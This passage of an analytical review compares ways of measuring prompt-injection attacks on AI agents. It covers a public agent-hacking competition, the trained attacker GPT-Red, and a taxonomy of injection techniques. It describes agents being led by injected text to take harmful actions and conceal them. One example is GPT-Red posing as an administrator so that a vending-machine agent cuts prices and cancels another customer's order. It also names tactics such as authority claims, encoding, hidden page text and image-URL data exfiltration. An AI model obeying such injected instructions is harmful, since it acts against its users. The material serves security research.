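Sharing a judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may make different errors on different systems. If a system's true failure rate is $\alpha$, its expected ASR on single attempts is

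$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here TPR is the share of real failures that the judge detects, and FPR is the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. The judge detects 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of other responses on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

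The same problem affects comparisons between attackers, because an attack that makes the victim ramble may produce more false alarms than one that gets a clear refusal.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) raises a broader objection. The paper surveys industry practice and the research literature, and finds it unclear what red teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. It describes red teaming as valuable, but states that presenting the practice as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

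### Where the two positions still disagree

Each side accepts part of the other's argument. Nasr and colleagues say their results aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure. They also warn that attackers can exploit automated judges, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure from their criticism. Neither side would object to a developer who trains an attacker, confirms a failure and fixes it.

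The measurement and security views differ over what a tester should try to estimate. Under the measurement framework, the tester must define a distribution of goals and a set of conditions. A security researcher can object that attackers change their goals and methods in response to the defence, so no fixed distribution describes them. But the framework also allows the tester to specify the attacker's resources. The highest success rate that anyone can reach with 100 queries is a well-defined quantity, and it is close to what the security researcher wants to estimate.

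No test measures a model's worst-case vulnerability directly. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on it, as with exploitability in games, so a lower attack success rate may just mean that the model's weaknesses are harder to find. The worst-case view is therefore better suited to rejecting a defence than to ranking models, which it does poorly. A developer who claims that a new model is safer than the last one is comparing models, and so needs to meet the measurement researchers' conditions.

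### How people attacked the same kinds of agent

The best data for comparing trained attackers with people come from a public competition in late 2025, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition with support from AI developers and government institutes. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which an agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

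Each scenario began with a user's ordinary request and had one place where an outsider could insert text, such as an email or a web page. Participants had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep its final reply from revealing the attack. A program usually checked the action, and a language model usually scored the reply. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the organisers gave the models random names.

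People could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt, or 12.8% per submission.

The choice of test can also change which model looks weakest. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, at 2.5%, but Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) were now weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%). The ranking changed even though the models and scenarios were nearly the same in both tests, which supports the measurement researchers' warning.

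Other results support the worst-case view. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Once such a template exists, other attackers can copy it, as human players copied the ring attack in Go, so the average success rate is a poor measure of the danger.

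Those 63 attacks also show that people, like trained attackers, repeat what works, particularly when there is a prize. A competition can still produce varied attacks, though, because hundreds of participants can each favour a different one, whereas a single trained attacker that settles on one attack provides no such variety.

### GPT-Red against human testers

Wallace and colleagues reused the competition's scenarios to test GPT-Red. They removed the human attack from each scenario, had a model write a replacement, and used GPT-5.1 as the victim. GPT-5.5, which has no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without querying the victim, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red had trained on different scenarios but did best, succeeding in far more scenarios than the human testers.

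That is a much clearer win than Perez and colleagues' attacker had over paid workers, and it came on tasks that the people had also attempted. But the comparison is uneven, because GPT-5.1 joined the competition only for its last wave and participants had less time with it than with most other models. The participants' experience also varied widely, and a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. A developer has more reason to worry about those few than about the average participant.

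The competition's published rates also count every human draft as an attempt. If the human average in GPT-Red's test is calculated the same way, the comparison favours GPT-Red, because its trial queries come before its final attack and aren't counted as attempts.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues found that human testers succeeded in 100% of cases and an automated search in 69%. This does not necessarily contradict Wallace and colleagues, who compare average success rates, because Nasr and colleagues counted a case as a human success if any of more than 500 participants solved it. GPT-Red could beat the average person by a wide margin and still miss attacks that a large group of people found. The automated search also differed from GPT-Red in that it used a language model that proposed changes to earlier attacks but had not been trained as an attacker.

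Wallace and colleagues similarly caution that their result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison gave both sides the same scenarios to work on, so it didn't test the ability to find new ones.

Human attackers and GPT-Red converged on at least one strategy. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the human attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful was text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, with an attack success rate of 4.3%. GPT-Red learned the same strategy during training, and Wallace and colleagues describe the discovery as independent. This is some evidence that trained attackers find weaknesses that people also exploit. But the next two human strategies succeeded 4.1% and 4.0% of the time, so the ranking means little. GPT-Red also started from a pretrained model, so it may have begun with some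 knowledge of how people attack AI systems.

### Tests outside the training environments

Wallace and colleagues also let GPT-Red attack a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the agent, which talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red's goals were to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

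GPT-Red achieved all three by posing as a trusted administrator. It had only a description of the agent, which put it closer to a real attacker's position than the competition scenarios did. But it could also rehearse in a simulation, which an outsider would have had to build. The test covered one system and had no human attacker for comparison, so it shows that the attacks can work outside a laboratory but not how often they would.

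In another test, GPT-Red had to steal data from a coding agent in ten different tasks. The agent was based on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. GPT-Red could do the tasks in any order and apply what it learned from one to the next. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 three times each and tracked how many tasks each attacker had solved as it generated more text. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

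The result suggests that the training adds something that extra effort by an ordinary model doesn't. It also means a test of easy tasks could fail to detect the difference. The comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how either would do against a skilled person.

### What the laboratory gives an attacker

The tests differ from a real attack in several ways, and not all of them make the attacker look stronger than it would be.

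| In the tests | For a real attacker | Likely effect on the measured ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can test drafts on the victim | May have access to the same model, but rarely with the target's instructions, tools and data | Too high |
| GPT-Red can sometimes see everything the victim did, and often its token likelihoods | Usually sees much less, perhaps nothing | Too high |
| The attacker sees the user's request or the conversation so far | Has to guess or find out | Too high |
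| No filters or other safeguards surround the model | Often has to get past them | Too high |
| The tester assigns a goal and a place to insert the attack | Has to find a way in, but can choose the easiest target | Could be either |
| The attacker controls one piece of content | May plant several, or come back later | Too low |
| GPT-Red's training used as much compute as a production model's reinforcement learning | Usually has far less, but can copy an attack that works | Too high for most attackers |

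Attackers gain a large advantage from seeing how the victim responds. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each response than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. Someone who plants text on a web page for a stranger's agent to read gets no such feedback, but an attacker who buys the same product can get much of it by practising on their own copy.

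Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out system-level safeguards inflates GPT-Red's success rates. Dziemian and colleagues asked model providers to switch these safeguards off for the competition. They describe the competition's attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action to aim for.

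This is too strong if it means that no attacker could do better. The competition gave participants generous access, but its ASR is an average over people of varying skill. GPT-Red's results on the same scenarios show that a better attacker can succeed more often. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, partly because participants spread their effort unevenly across models and scenarios.

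Artificial scenarios may add a further bias. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time in scenarios with software tools, many of which relied on simulated responses, and 2.51% of the time in coding scenarios based on real transcripts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may look more like the models' safety training. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show how much realism matters.

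We can't combine these biases into one correction factor because the size of each depends on the product and the attacker. Some biases also affect which attacks the test finds, as well as how often those attacks succeed.

### Comparing with attacks on defended and real systems

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) provide some evidence on this in *SoK*, a survey of how people construct prompt injections. They labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by filters and other defences. They also analysed 13 publicly disclosed incidents involving real products. Nearly all the attacks contained a direct instruction. The table shows what else they contained. One attack can appear in several rows.

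| Type of construction | Benchmarks | Competition against defences | Disclosed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a trusted source's format | 35% | 76% | 5 of 13 |
| Disguising the text, for example by encoding it | 5% | 69% | 1 of 13 |
| Social pressure, such as claims of authority | 29% | 67% | 2 of 13 |
| Inventing a role or fictional situation | 14% | 4% | 2 of 13 |
| Dictating the form of the response | 8% | 12% | 2 of 13 |

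People facing active defences disguised their attacks far more often than benchmark authors did, which makes sense because an attacker has little reason to hide text that nothing inspects. The same probably applies to a trained attacker. If it trains against a model without filters, it gets no reward for evading them, so a final test that adds filters would measure an attacker that had never prepared for them. This might produce a low ASR and false confidence in the filters, the error that Nasr and colleagues describe.

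The disclosed incidents resemble the benchmarks more than the competition in how often attackers disguised the text, but with only 13 cases, mostly in systems connected to tools, this could easily be chance. More importantly, Damianakis and Psounis note that the decisive trick in many of the incidents was in the delivery rather than the wording. Attackers hid instructions in parts of a page that people don't see, or got data out through the address of an image. GPT-Red and the competition participants usually received a fixed place to insert their text, so they had little opportunity to discover new routes into or out of a system. The tests are therefore likely to underestimate this type of weakness.

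Under the same classification, nearly all the successful attacks by Climbing the Hill, the trained attacker in the AutoPI experiments, included a claim of authority. Social pressure of any kind was less common in the human attacks on the email assistant. The comparison is rough because the settings differ and the human figure includes failed attacks, so it doesn't prove that training caused the difference. But the difference fits the earlier evidence that trained attackers overuse whatever works best against their victim.

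None of these studies directly compares a trained attacker's prompts with attacks recorded in actual use. Disclosed incidents are a poor basis for comparison because they include only successful attacks that somebody chose to publish. Injections collected from the open web would be better because they include failures. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.
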